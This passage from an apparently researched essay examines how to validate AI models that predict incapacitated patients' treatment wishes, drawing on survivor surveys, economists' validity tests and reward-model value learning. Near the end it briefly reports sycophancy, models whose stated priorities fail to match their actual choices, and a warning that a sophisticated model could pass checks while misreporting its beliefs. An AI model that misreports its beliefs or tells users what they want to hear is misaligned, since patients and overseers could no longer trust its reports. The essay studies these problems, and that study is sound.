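Of the 13 people who answered, 11 (85 percent) said yes, which is surprisingly high for people with such severe disabilities. But 26 of the original 39 gave no answer, so approval across the whole group could be anywhere from 28 percent, if all 26 would have said no, to 95 percent, if all would have said yes.

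*Spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage* (Schwiddessen, Malinova and colleagues, 2024) reports on patients in Germany whose surgeons had used a drug to dissolve a blood clot in the brain. Of 312 patients, 27 answered for themselves, on average about six years later, and all 27 approved of the treatment. Relatives answered for another 31 patients, some of whom had died, and approved in 25 cases. The overall approval rate of 90 percent therefore covers only 58 of the 312 patients. The patients who answered for themselves were less disabled and about ten years younger than those whose relatives answered.

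Even without the missing patients, these 27 would be of little use for testing a predictor, because the majority baseline is 100 percent.

Kiphuth, Köhrmann and colleagues (2010), in *Retrospective agreement and consent to neurocritical care is influenced by functional outcome*, lost touch with far fewer patients. Of 796 people admitted to a German neurological intensive care unit, they excluded 63 for reasons such as a short stay for monitoring and lost touch with 29. One year later, they asked the remaining 704 patients or their relatives whether they would agree to the same treatment again, given the outcome.

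| Condition after one year | Approved | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no disability | 94% | 155 patients |
| Mild to moderate disability | 76% | 80 patients, 16 relatives |
| Severe disability | 19% | 59 patients, 102 relatives |
| Dead | 38% | 292 relatives |

The 19 percent is hard to reconcile with the Australian results. Relatives gave most of the answers in that row and may have been more negative than the patients, but this can't explain the whole difference. Only 30 of the 161 answers were approvals, so even if every approval came from a patient, only 51 percent of the 59 patients who answered for themselves would have approved.

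The two German studies also found different approval rates for the same illness. Among patients who were severely disabled after a brain hemorrhage, 3 of 41 approved in the intensive care study, compared with 8 of 11 in the surgery study. Both counts include relatives' answers. The surgeons had chosen patients they thought could benefit, and those patients had years longer to get used to disability. Unhappy patients may also have been less willing to take part. These studies can't show how much each factor contributed.

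Relatives' answers are a poor substitute for the patient's own. If a study tested whether a program predicts better than relatives do, scoring both against relatives' answers would guarantee that the relatives won. Relatives can also disagree about what the patient was like. Ahmad built a chatbot from his late father's letters and recorded conversations, and it felt true to the easygoing man he had known. UW Bothell recounts that his older siblings remembered their father as strict.

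### What psychiatric patients say

Doctors in many countries can admit people to a psychiatric hospital against their will. Part of the justification is that patients may agree with the decision once the worst of the illness has passed. Researchers have tested this on a larger scale than anyone has with brain injury. In *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which covers ten European countries, 847 of 1,353 patients (63 percent) approved of their admission three months later. Among those whom staff had medicated by force, 58 percent approved, compared with 65 percent of the others.

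The 1,353 patients who answered were two-thirds of those in the study. About 675 others gave no answer, so approval across the whole group could be anywhere from 42 to 75 percent, depending on how they would have answered. In England, interviewers waited a year and reached about a quarter of the eligible patients. Only 40 percent of those they reached thought their admission had been justified.

These patients' answers have an advantage over those of people with brain injuries, because someone who recovers from a psychotic episode may return to much the same views as before, whereas a severe brain injury can leave lasting changes in how a person thinks. But some of those who disapproved may still have been ill, since about one in nine of the European patients was still in hospital at the three-month interview.

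Interviewers should also ask patients whether they would have chosen their treatment, because a predictor of choices should be scored only on that answer. A patient who says "I needed it" doesn't necessarily mean that they would have chosen it. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, a study at two South African hospitals, found that two-thirds of patients recognized at discharge that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over one-third were pleased about it. Many of the patients interviewed for *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* disliked their time in hospital and later accepted that it had been necessary.

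### Outcome, adaptation and memory

Even a survivor who answers the right question knows how the treatment turned out, which nobody knew at the time of the decision. Suppose an operation is equally likely to lead to a good recovery or severe disability. A woman would have refused it because she feared disability more than death. Her surrogate accepts it, she recovers well, and she is delighted. A program that predicted her refusal was right about what she would have chosen, but her approval makes it look wrong. The same prediction would have looked right if she had ended up disabled and angry.

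The intensive care results may partly reflect this, since approval fell from 94 to 19 percent as disability increased. These results show which outcomes people can accept, but the patient or surrogate has to choose before knowing the outcome. Researchers could instead give survivors the original odds and ask what they would have decided. This is a better question, although people find it hard to set aside what they now know.

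Survivors may also have adapted to their disability. According to *A study of the opinions of Swedish healthcare personnel regarding acceptable outcome*, researchers who pooled three European trials of skull surgery for stroke counted a fairly severe level of disability as a favorable outcome because survivors said they didn't regret the operation. The article argues that it is more realistic to conclude that these patients had adapted to a life they might once have thought unacceptable. It adds that approval is lower in some other studies, especially among older people.

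Adaptation makes a survivor's answer a poor standard if the model is meant to predict what she last preferred before losing capacity. It matters less if the model is meant to predict what she would choose with full information, unless the illness has also changed her values.

A researcher could ask survivors what they wanted before they fell ill instead of what they want now, but their answers would then depend on memory. A press release on Scoop describes a study by the psychologists Stefanie Sharman, Maryanne Garry, Peter Ditto and others, who tested whether people notice when wishes about end-of-life treatment change. Potential surrogates were even less likely to notice these changes than the people whose wishes had changed, and had false memories in 86 percent of cases. The researchers recommended that living wills carry an expiration date, so that people would have to review them.

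A survivor may therefore say sincerely that she always wanted a ventilator, even though she once refused one. Her husband's agreement is weak confirmation, because his memory may have changed to match her present view. The only good protection against this error is a record made before the illness. If researchers asked the same people before and after their illness, they could count how often the answers differ and judge how much to trust survivors who have no earlier record.

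### Patients who can never answer

Moin objected to survey studies because hospitals would mostly want predictors for patients who have no surrogate. The same objection applies to interviews with survivors. When a patient dies or remains unable to speak, researchers can still question the family, but if there is no family, they have to leave the patient out of the study.

The objection is decisive for patients who arrive unconscious and alone and never recover, but it is weaker for other patients without relatives. Some of them do recover, and some have capacity when they enter hospital and lose it later, so researchers could deliberately recruit them. Hospitals could also ask patients who have capacity on admission about their wishes, even when no one is running a study. Fewer people would then need a predictor, but those who still did would be the hardest to test it on.

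### How wide the uncertainty is

A program's accuracy among patients who recover can differ greatly from its accuracy among all patients. Suppose that 100 patients lose capacity and 30 recover. The program's prediction matches what 24 of those 30 say, so its accuracy among them is 80 percent. Nobody knows how many of the other 70 predictions were right. If none were, the program's accuracy over all 100 patients is 24 percent, and if all were, it is 94 percent.

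In general, if *r* is the share of patients who recover, *a* the accuracy among them and *u* the unknown accuracy among the rest, overall accuracy is

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*u*.

Since *u* can be anything from 0 to 1, the range is always as wide as the share of patients who never answer. A larger study doesn't narrow it if the same share recovers. With 3,000 patients instead of 100, the range would still be 70 points wide.

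It also assumes that the survivors' answers are correct. If 3 of the 30 misreport what they would have wanted, the program may have been right about anywhere from 21 to 27 of them, and the range widens to 21–97 percent.

Researchers can narrow the range only by getting answers from more patients or by making assumptions about those who gave none. New technology may provide a few more answers. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026) reports that unresponsive patients in intensive care controlled a computer tone with their minds through EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. Weighing a treatment choice is much harder than controlling a tone, but if such a device eventually let 10 more patients in 100 answer, the range would shrink from 70 points to 60.

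Assumptions can narrow it much further:

| Assumed accuracy among the 70 who don't recover | Accuracy over all 100 |
|---|---|
| Anything | 24–94% |
| No higher than among those who recover | 24–80% |
| Between 50% and 80% | 59–80% |
| Between 70% and 90% | 73–87% |
| The same as among those who recover | 80% |

A researcher who reports 80 percent as the program's accuracy is assuming the last row, perhaps without noticing. That assumption would be reasonable if recovery were unrelated to how predictable a patient was. But people who recover tend to be younger and less badly injured than those who don't, and they may want different things.

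A more careful researcher could assume that the program is equally accurate for patients of the same age, whether or not they recover. Suppose 40 of the 100 patients are under 65, and 24 of them recover, while only 6 of the 60 older patients do. The program is right about 21 of the 24 younger survivors and 3 of the 6 older ones, which again makes 24 out of 30. Applying those rates to everyone gives 35 correct predictions among the younger patients and 30 among the older ones, or 65 percent overall instead of 80.

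This estimate depends heavily on six older survivors, and patients of the same age can differ in other ways. Researchers could also group patients by diagnosis and severity, and compare those who recovered within days with those who took months. If predictions were less accurate for patients who took longer to recover, they would probably be even less accurate for patients who never recovered. That would support the assumption in the second row that the program does no better for them.

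It isn't safe to assume that the program is right at least half the time. In the study by Kiphuth and colleagues, a rule that predicted approval for everyone would have matched 94 percent of the answers from patients with little or no disability, but only 19 percent of those given by or for severely disabled patients. A program trained mainly on patients who recovered well could fail in the same way.

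Asking patients before they lose capacity would provide the best support for any of these assumptions. Researchers would then have answers from people who later died as well as from people who recovered, and could directly measure the difference in prediction accuracy between the two groups. They would still have to assume that the difference was similar for patients like S, whose illness came without warning.

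Comparing two predictors requires weaker assumptions than estimating the accuracy of either one. Suppose that relatives are right about 18 of the 30 patients who recover, so the program leads by 6. The researchers don't know who was right about the other 70, but they know both predictions for each patient. Where the predictions agree, they are both right or both wrong, and the lead doesn't change. If they disagree for 14 of the 70 and the choice is yes or no, the program's final lead must be between −8 and 20 patients. The program stays ahead if it was right in at least 5 of the 14 disagreements. To make this calculation, researchers have to record both predictions for every patient at the start, including those who never recover.

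## Tests of validity that need no true answer

Surveys and interviews with survivors test a predictor on people who, unlike S, can answer. Economists have a similar problem when they ask what a clean river is worth to people who will never buy one. They have no market price to compare the answers with, so they check whether the answers change with things that should matter and stay the same when only irrelevant things change. Researchers could run similar checks on a prediction about S herself.

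### How economists judge values without a price

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska, and the state funded a survey of how much Americans would pay to avoid another spill like it. The total came to about $3 billion, while another study put the direct loss from missed recreation at $4 million. In *Contingent Valuation*, Carson (2012), who worked on the survey, attributes the difference to the value people place on somewhere they may never visit.

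No purchase reveals that kind of value, so economists use stated-preference surveys, which ask people what they would choose. They judge the results by several standards:

- Content validity: whether the survey asks the right question clearly. For a survey about three American river basins, researchers used a scale with six levels, from a natural state to extreme degradation. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reports that ecologists catalogued data from 19,000 sites to map the waters on this scale. Respondents could then vote on a definite improvement instead of on "better water".
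- Theoretical validity: whether answers move as theory predicts. Fewer people should vote for a policy as its price rises, and a larger benefit should be worth at least as much as a smaller one that it contains.
- Convergent validity: whether different measures of the same thing agree. Economists can compare what anglers say a fishing site is worth with what they spend on traveling there. In 616 comparisons of this general kind, Carson and his colleagues found that survey values averaged 0.89 times the values inferred from behavior.
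- Criterion validity: whether answers match something closer to the truth. In a few US cases, economists have compared a survey with the real vote on a nearly identical ballot proposal, and the two were close.
- Incentive compatibility: whether the format rewards an honest answer. A woman who wants a new park has a reason to promise a large donation, so that the fundraising goes ahead, and then to let others pay. A yes-or-no vote on a tax that everyone would have to pay removes that reason.
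- Consequentiality: whether respondents believe their answers could affect a decision. When experimenters tell people that a payment is purely hypothetical, they typically offer more than people who really have to pay. The median ratio in one review was 1.35.

Johnston et al., in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, recommend that every study test for construct validity, which includes theoretical and convergent validity. They add that most studies can't be compared with a true value, and that the survey might be unnecessary if one were available. Likewise, S's doctors wouldn't need a prediction if they could ask her.

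Economists still disagree about what these tests have shown. In a well-known study, shoppers were willing to pay about the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil. Critics concluded that such answers don't measure value at all. But the survey had told shoppers that this was "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the bird population, so they had some reason to treat the three numbers alike. When another economist repeated the study with 1 and 10 percent of the population, people offered clearly more to save the larger share.

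In *Contingent Valuation*, Diamond and Hausman wanted surveys to pass an adding-up test, in which the values of two parts have to sum to the value of the whole. They knew of no survey that had passed. Carson, who has conducted such surveys for government agencies for decades, replies that students failed the same test with coffee and pizza. If people's choices about ordinary goods don't add up, a survey that reproduced their preferences perfectly would fail too. Before using a test to reject an answer, people need a good reason to think a correct answer would pass it.

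### Six language models and a water-quality vote

Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, apply these standards to language models. They used the river survey, which Kling had helped write, and had six models advise a household of four on how to vote on policies. Each policy would improve the water and cost the household a yearly tax for five years. The researchers combined three improvements, three regions, three household incomes and ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000, and gave each model every combination ten times, for a total of 16,200 votes.

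The model acts as an adviser because an adviser who recommends paying less for a policy that delivers more has made a mistake, whereas a person who would pay less may just find the question hard.

Two of the older models failed the price test at an income of $75,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes in all 600 votes of the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year, and GPT-4o mini recommended a yes in 87 percent of votes at that price. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, recommended a yes less often as the tax rose, falling to 0 and 8 percent of votes, respectively, at $3,000.

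The clearest test of sensitivity to the amount of improvement compared a policy that raised all waters to at least the second-best level with one that raised them only to the third-best. The more ambitious policy includes everything in the other, so it should never be worth less. The researchers found one violation, small enough to be chance. Another test compared the household's own watershed with the whole region, which contains that watershed and is about 25 times larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region below the watershed in five of eight comparisons, while the two newest models passed every comparison that could be scored. In 69 comparisons, a higher income never lowered the value a model gave.

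Some of these passes are very weak evidence of validity. A model that recommends a yes at almost any price can hardly fail a test of whether it assigns a higher value to a larger benefit. Many values also lay above the highest tax offered, so the researchers could not tell which of two policies the model rated higher.

The newest models' values were also very high. For a one-level improvement in the local watershed, Sonnet 5's answers implied that the household should pay up to $1,155 a year and Terra's implied $1,623, while the average for people in the original survey was $316. Across all the policies, the two models' values averaged about four and six times the human values. A 10 percent higher income raised the models' values by roughly 10 to 22 percent, while surveys of people usually find an increase well below 10 percent.

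The human average also comes from a survey, so it isn't the truth either. But the two models were advising the same household about the same policies, so where their values differ this much, at least one must be wrong. The tests of price, amount and income could not reveal this because they check only which direction an answer moves. If someone multiplied all of a model's values by ten, its answers would still move in the right direction on every test.

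Alexander and Kling conclude that passing such a test shows that a model's answers are coherent, but not that they are correct. They note that a model could pass by using a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance, without weighing the details of the policy.

### Four tests for a treatment-preference model

Predictions about treatment don't involve prices, but they should change in response to some facts and not others. Researchers could test this with cases like that of Mr. L, an invented patient. He is a 79-year-old retired bus driver on a ventilator with severe pneumonia. He will die without the ventilator, but with another six weeks on it, he has a 40 percent chance of living at home again.

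Suppose most men of Mr. L's age would refuse. His emails suggest that he is different. At 60 he spent five months in hospital after a motorcycle crash, and he wrote afterwards that it had been worth every day. He now looks after his wife and often writes that he has to outlive her.

Two models receive his emails along with his age, sex and diagnosis. One uses the emails, while the other in effect ignores them and predicts what men of 79 usually want. Researchers who see only the predictions could run four tests:

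1. Worsen the prognosis. They lower the chance of going home from 40 to 5 percent and change nothing else. The predicted chance that Mr. L would accept the ventilator should fall, or at least not rise.
2. Change irrelevant wording. The doctor's note now reads "he insists that he had been breathless for a week" instead of "he reports". The prediction should stay the same.
3. Elicit the same value in another way. They ask the model directly for the lowest chance of going home at which Mr. L would accept. The answer should match the point at which its yes-or-no predictions change from refusal to acceptance.
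4. Substitute another person's record. They replace his emails with those of another retired bus driver of 79, who told his children after a week in hospital that he would never go through that again. The illness and prognosis stay the same, but the prediction should change.

| | Model that uses the emails | Model that uses only age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that he accepts, at the start | 85% | 35% |
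| After the prognosis worsens | 40% | 10% |
| After the note changes | 84% | 35% |
| Lowest acceptable chance, from yes-or-no predictions | 10% | 60% |
| Lowest acceptable chance, asked directly | 10% | 60% |
| With the other man's emails | 30% | 35% |

The model that repeats the stereotype passes the tests of prognosis, wording and agreement, because its picture of a typical man of 79 is coherent and typical men also care about their chances. It fails only when the researchers replace the emails and its prediction doesn't change.

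If predicted acceptance of a treatment rises as the prognosis worsens, the model is probably using the odds wrongly, but the bird study shows why researchers should first check their own assumption that acceptance should fall. Worse odds are a reason to refuse six weeks on a ventilator. They may not be a reason to refuse an experimental drug, because a patient who is almost certain to die has less to lose. A prediction that doesn't change with the prognosis can be right for one patient, such as a man who wants to live whatever the odds, but not for every patient.

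If the prediction changes with the wording of the note, it partly reflects how the doctor felt about Mr. L. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested clinical notes that cast doubt on patients' symptoms, blamed them for not following treatment or described them in degrading terms, and found that such wording skewed language models' decisions. The researchers used 1,920 queries for each model and medical condition, varying both the notes and the patients' demographic details.

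Wording that reveals which answer a relative hopes for is also irrelevant to what S values. Alexander and Kling compare incentive compatibility in surveys with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. S's husband and her parents disagree, so each side could phrase the question to the model in a way that reveals the answer they want. If each side got that answer, neither could use it as evidence about S.

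When two ways of asking give different answers, at least one answer is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. For example, when asked about the rivers, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave median answers between $575 and $1,650 for the most a household should pay, although it had recommended voting for a $3,000 tax at a lower income.

If the prediction stays the same when researchers substitute another person's record, it doesn't depend on what is distinctive about the original. It may still be correct, because two men with very different emails may want the same treatment. One substitution therefore isn't enough to reject a model, and researchers would need many. They should also run the model on the original record several times to see how much the prediction varies by chance, much as they measure test-retest agreement in people.

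Passing all four tests would still not show that the model is right about Mr. L. A model could pass them even if it predicted refusal from evidence that a person wanted to live. Its predictions could still fall as the prognosis worsened, stay the same when notes were reworded, agree across formats and change with the record, but they would be wrong for most people with strong views. To detect this error, researchers would need to compare the predictions with recorded answers or with values they had planted themselves.

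### Choosing whose record to substitute

The substitute has to resemble the patient in traits such as age and sex. If researchers gave the stereotype model the record of a 25-year-old woman, its prediction would change because of her age and sex, and the model would pass the test.

In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed a comparison of this kind while studying which of a user's past records a language model should read. They replaced one record at a time with another user's, matched for subject, relevance to the current question, length and, where possible, date. They did not match what the user had done, because that was the personal part. They also compared the model's performance with and without records.

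Both comparisons would help with Mr. L. His email about the motorcycle crash might improve the model's predictions of answers he gave earlier. If another man's email about a long hospital stay improves them just as much, the model has learned something about how people discuss hospitals and nothing particular to Mr. L. Without known answers, however, researchers can see that a record changes a prediction but not whether the change is an improvement.

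Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used known answers to test this on a large scale. They subtracted the average human answer to each survey question, leaving only the differences between people. In their main dataset, predictions from a person's full earlier survey record explained 4.44 percent of the variation in these differences. When they assigned each person's predictions to somebody else, the figure never exceeded 0.036 percent in 10,000 attempts.

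The predictions therefore contained a little real information about individuals. Predicting the average answer for everyone was still more accurate than the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. Inconsistent answers can't explain most of what the model missed. In a dataset where people answered the same questions twice, about 61 percent of the variation between them was stable. Most of this stable variation was in how each person answered particular questions, and the model recovered only about a tenth of that question-specific part.

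Some of the information was also demographic. A model given only people's demographic traits explained 2.19 percent of the variation, about half as much as one given the full record. Assigning predictions to a random participant removes this information too, so a model based only on demographic stereotypes would have shown the same kind of fall. To measure what the rest of the record adds, the researchers would have to swap predictions between people with the same demographic traits.

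Average accuracy can hide the difference almost completely. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which drew on the same pool of participants, reported an accuracy of 0.748 with the full record and 0.746 with demographic facts alone, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A hospital with only these two scores could not tell whether a predictor had learned anything about its patients beyond their age, sex and background.

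Stereotyping can even improve a model's average accuracy. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, had seven models answer 55 questions about values as each of 1,000 people from an international survey. Adding a demographic profile brought five of the models closer to people's real answers on average. But in the most extreme model, 83 percent of the simulated people were closer to the middle of their demographic group than the real people were. Comparing real members of the same group would give about 50 percent.

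Zhong and colleagues treat this as a loss of individuality. But the profiles contained only demographic facts, and with so little information even an excellent predictor would often have to make predictions near the middle of the group. Their result shows how a model can become more accurate without capturing what is particular to the individual, but not that it would fail to use better evidence if it had some.

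In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models better evidence, of the kind a P4 would use. Each model received a person's Facebook posts and filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. The answers were not consistently more accurate than those given without posts, and longer extracts did not reliably help. The models did best with people near the middle of each personality scale, where a generic answer is almost right. The models tested, including GPT-4, are now old, and predicting someone's personality is different from predicting their treatment choice.

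### Acknowledging a patient's values and acting on them

Researchers can also keep the patient the same and change only what he says he wants. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, did this with four language models and two cases, a patient having chemotherapy and one with chest discomfort, anxiety and substance use. Each case had 13 versions, one with no stated preference and 12 in which the patient stated one, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. The models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. Each model was run once on each version, for a total of 104 trials.

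Every model's output acknowledged the patient's values in every usable trial that included them, but the ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, depending on the model. Eight of the statements should have moved the rating in a particular direction. DeepSeek-R1's ratings moved in that direction for all eight, GPT-5.2's and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's for six each, and Gemini 3 Pro's for five. A rating that didn't move counted as a miss.

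Basu describes the shifts as 3 to 7 percent of the maximum, but the study's index gives 13 to 27 percent. Even that index understates the shifts, because it assumes a maximum change of four points. Claude and Gemini started at 2, so a patient who wanted gentler treatment could lower their ratings by only one point. Nobody knows how far the ratings should have moved, since a patient with chest discomfort may need the same first tests whatever he values. So a move in the wrong direction is clearer evidence of a fault than a small move in the right direction.

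The study is also small, and the models produced the ratings themselves. Its instructions told the models to take preferences into account, so they might respond to preferences less without that prompt. Basu tried stronger instructions on GPT-5.2. Telling it to list the patient's values and explain how each affected its decision slightly reduced the average shift. Telling it to score every option against those values raised the number of shifts in the correct direction from four to five out of eight in the case used for this test. None of the changes was statistically significant.

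The study shows that a model can mention a patient's values without changing its recommendation in the expected way. If a P4's output gave S's love of independence as the reason for its prediction, her family could check this by removing the evidence of that trait from her record and rerunning the model.

A model's choices can also be inconsistent with the probabilities it states. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical diagnosis tasks, each with 200 cases and five repetitions. The model estimated the probability that the patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or make no diagnosis.

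Their sufficiency test checks whether the stated probability reflects all the information the model used in its diagnosis. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 percent chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 20 of them. If the stated probability left nothing out, the disease should be about as common among those 20 as among the other 80. But if 12 of the 20 have it (60 percent), compared with 18 of the 80 (22.5 percent), the diagnoses contain information that the stated probability doesn't.

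All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though mostly by small amounts. Using the choice as well as the estimate reduced the error in predicting the condition by about 15 percent on average for Llama and 5 to 6 percent for the other models.

A second test is whether choices shift in the right direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. In another 6, the results were compatible with no shift over parts of the probability range. In the remaining one, Llama on childhood fever, choices clearly shifted the wrong way at some point.

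Researchers could run this second test on a treatment-preference model without knowing what any patient wanted. The model should recommend a ventilator more often when it estimates that patients are more likely to accept one. The sufficiency test, however, requires the true answer for each case, so researchers could run it only on people who can still answer.

Passing the sufficiency test alone proves very little. A model that stated random probabilities and made random choices would pass, because its choices would reveal nothing about the patients. Even passing both tests shows only that the model's choices could have come from someone who believed the stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues describe this as closer to failing to disprove the stated beliefs than to proving them, and they warn that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while misreporting its beliefs.

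## Applying these methods to AI systems that learn human values

A P4 would learn one patient's values so that other people could act on them. Developers of AI systems attempt the same thing for everyone who uses their products. They can't write down everything people want, so they try to infer it from choices, words or ratings. This is called value learning, and developers have to check its results, often without a true answer to compare them with.

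### How a reward model works

The usual tool for value learning is the reward model, a model that scores an AI system's outputs as people would. Developers typically build and use one in four steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A human rater says which answer is better.
3. The developers train the reward model on many such comparisons, so that it gives the preferred answer a higher score.
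4. They train the language model to write answers that score highly, or have it write many answers and keep the one with the highest score.

A reward model, like a PPP, learns from what people say they prefer. Developers also usually assume that raters follow the same choice formula as Cheng's synthetic patients, in which a rater picks the better of two answers more reliably when the difference in quality is larger.

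For everyday requests, the true answer is often available. Someone who asks for a summary of a long email can read both and say whether the summary is good. The answer is unavailable in at least three other situations.

Some outputs are too complex for people to judge. A rater who compares two plans for a city's water supply may prefer the one that sounds more expert, even if it has a flaw that would take an engineer months to find. Her rating shows which document she prefers, but it is poor evidence of which water supply she would rather have.

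Developers may also want a system to follow the values people would hold after careful reflection. This resembles asking what a patient would choose if fully informed, and it has the same difficulty, because hardly anyone has reflected that carefully. Philosophers have proposed procedures for such reflection, such as John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgments about cases until they fit together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe all such proposals as underdefined and disputed.

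Finally, some of the people a decision affects can't be consulted. The water plan will affect residents who are now infants or not yet born. Like patients who arrive at a hospital unconscious and alone, they can't answer a survey, and no one who knows their values is available to answer for them.

### Why a perfect fit to choices is not enough

Even if a model matches every choice a person has ever made, it may be wrong about what the person values. Suppose Tom uses an AI assistant to order either a burger or a salad for dinner, and he orders the burger 100 evenings in a row. Two models explain this. In one, he prefers burgers. In the other, he would rather eat salad but is drawn more strongly to food he can have right away.

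| | Tom prefers burgers | Tom gives in to impulse |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a burger | 2 | 1 |
| Value of a salad | 1 | 2 |
| Extra pull of a burger he can have now | 0 | 3 |
| Prediction for tonight | Burger (2 against 1) | Burger (4 against 2) |
| Prediction for an order placed a week ahead | Burger (2 against 1) | Salad (2 against 1) |

Both models match all 100 choices, and another 1,000 evenings of choices would not distinguish them. Their predictions differ as soon as the assistant offers to take next week's order today. They also imply different actions for the assistant if Tom asks it to choose for him.

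In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much of this ambiguity remains with unlimited data of several types. They describe values with a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen. The ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same decision. If the assistant only has to guess what Tom will order tonight, it doesn't matter which model is right. But Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system learns in one environment and acts in another where actions have different consequences, the data may put essentially no limit on the learned rewards where the two environments differ.

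Different kinds of evidence can help. In this example, one order placed a week ahead would distinguish the two models. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a more general proof that researchers can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant that doesn't affect choices, if they observe the person in two environments that work differently enough. The proof assumes the researchers already know how the person turns values into choices.

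Without that assumption, the ambiguity comes back. Suppose Tom does order salad for next week. Everything he has done now also fits a third model, in which he prefers burgers, but when he plans ahead he orders what he thinks he ought to eat and is disappointed when it arrives. Armstrong and Mindermann call the rule that turns values into choices a planner. They show that for any behavior and any set of values, some planner turns those values into that behavior. The proof is almost trivial, since a planner could produce the same behavior whatever the person valued.

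The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- Tom values nothing, and ordering burgers is just what he does.
- Tom values exactly what he does, so he has never made a mistake.
- Tom values the opposite of what he does, and always picks what he likes least.

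"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that any sensible explanation of a person's behavior can be changed into one that fits equally well and is about as simple, by reversing both the person's values and the planner that turns those values into actions. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, so the result depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. It also argues, but doesn't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than some absurd ones. The sensible explanation would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision, and people disagree even about which decisions are irrational.

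Despite this result, Tom's friends probably do know what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about sensible behavior that they did not get from observation alone, and that developers have to build such assumptions into their systems. For example, developers might assume that Tom is sincere when he says he regrets a burger. Similarly, a surrogate for the patient who always refused injections relies on her regret about her fear of needles to distinguish that fear from a religious conviction. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, try a different assumption, that people start out choosing badly and improve with practice. They prove that some methods can then recover a person's preferences in some settings and that no guarantee is possible in others.

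*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related result that applies directly to a P4. It considers two possible worlds in which S leaves exactly the same personal archive, but she would refuse tube feeding in one and accept it in the other. Whatever method a program uses, its chances of being right in the two worlds add up to at most 100 percent, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. More emails would not help if they were also the same in both worlds. The proof requires the two archives to be statistically identical, though people who want different things usually write at least slightly different emails. When the archive is uninformative, a direct statement from S or a good reason to rule out one of the worlds would settle the question.

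### Inferring a model's own priorities from its choices

Researchers have the same difficulty when they study the values an AI system acts on. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient with heart disease. If *p* is the probability that the patient has the disease, the diagnosis is worthwhile when *p* times the harm of a missed case is greater than (1 − *p*) times the harm of a false alarm. If the model put the probability at 20 percent, it acted as if a missed case were more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If it put the probability at 50 percent, the same diagnosis shows only that it treated a missed case as worse than a false alarm.

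Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, dealt with this by asking models for the probability separately. They used the four diagnosis tasks from their study of whether models' choices fit their stated probabilities, and the models could again put off the decision. From the probabilities and choices, they estimated how much weight each model gave to avoiding a missed case, a false alarm and a delay. They also asked each model to report these weights, and checked how many of its choices the estimated and reported weights would each have predicted.

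| Model | Choices that fit the reported costs | Choices that fit the inferred costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |

The reported costs predicted the models' choices poorly. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, they matched less than a third of the choices, which is worse than random guessing among the three possible actions. The higher match rates for the inferred costs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers fitted those costs to the same choices. In some tasks the models also almost always put off the decision, so a rule that always predicted a delay might have scored well too.

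The researchers then told the models which costs to use. The inferred costs usually moved toward the requested ones, but GPT-5's moved the wrong way in 12.5 percent of settings with high reasoning and 25 percent with minimal reasoning. Giving a model the correct probability also changed the costs it appeared to use, although that information should have affected only its beliefs. Beliefs and values were therefore less separate than the method assumes. In practice, a hospital should infer a system's priorities from many of its decisions and not rely on its own description of them.

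### Held-out ratings and disagreement between raters

The most direct test of a reward model is to hide some human ratings from it and count how many it predicts. Researchers use the same survey method to test relatives and PPPs, and inconsistent answers limit the achievable accuracy in both cases.

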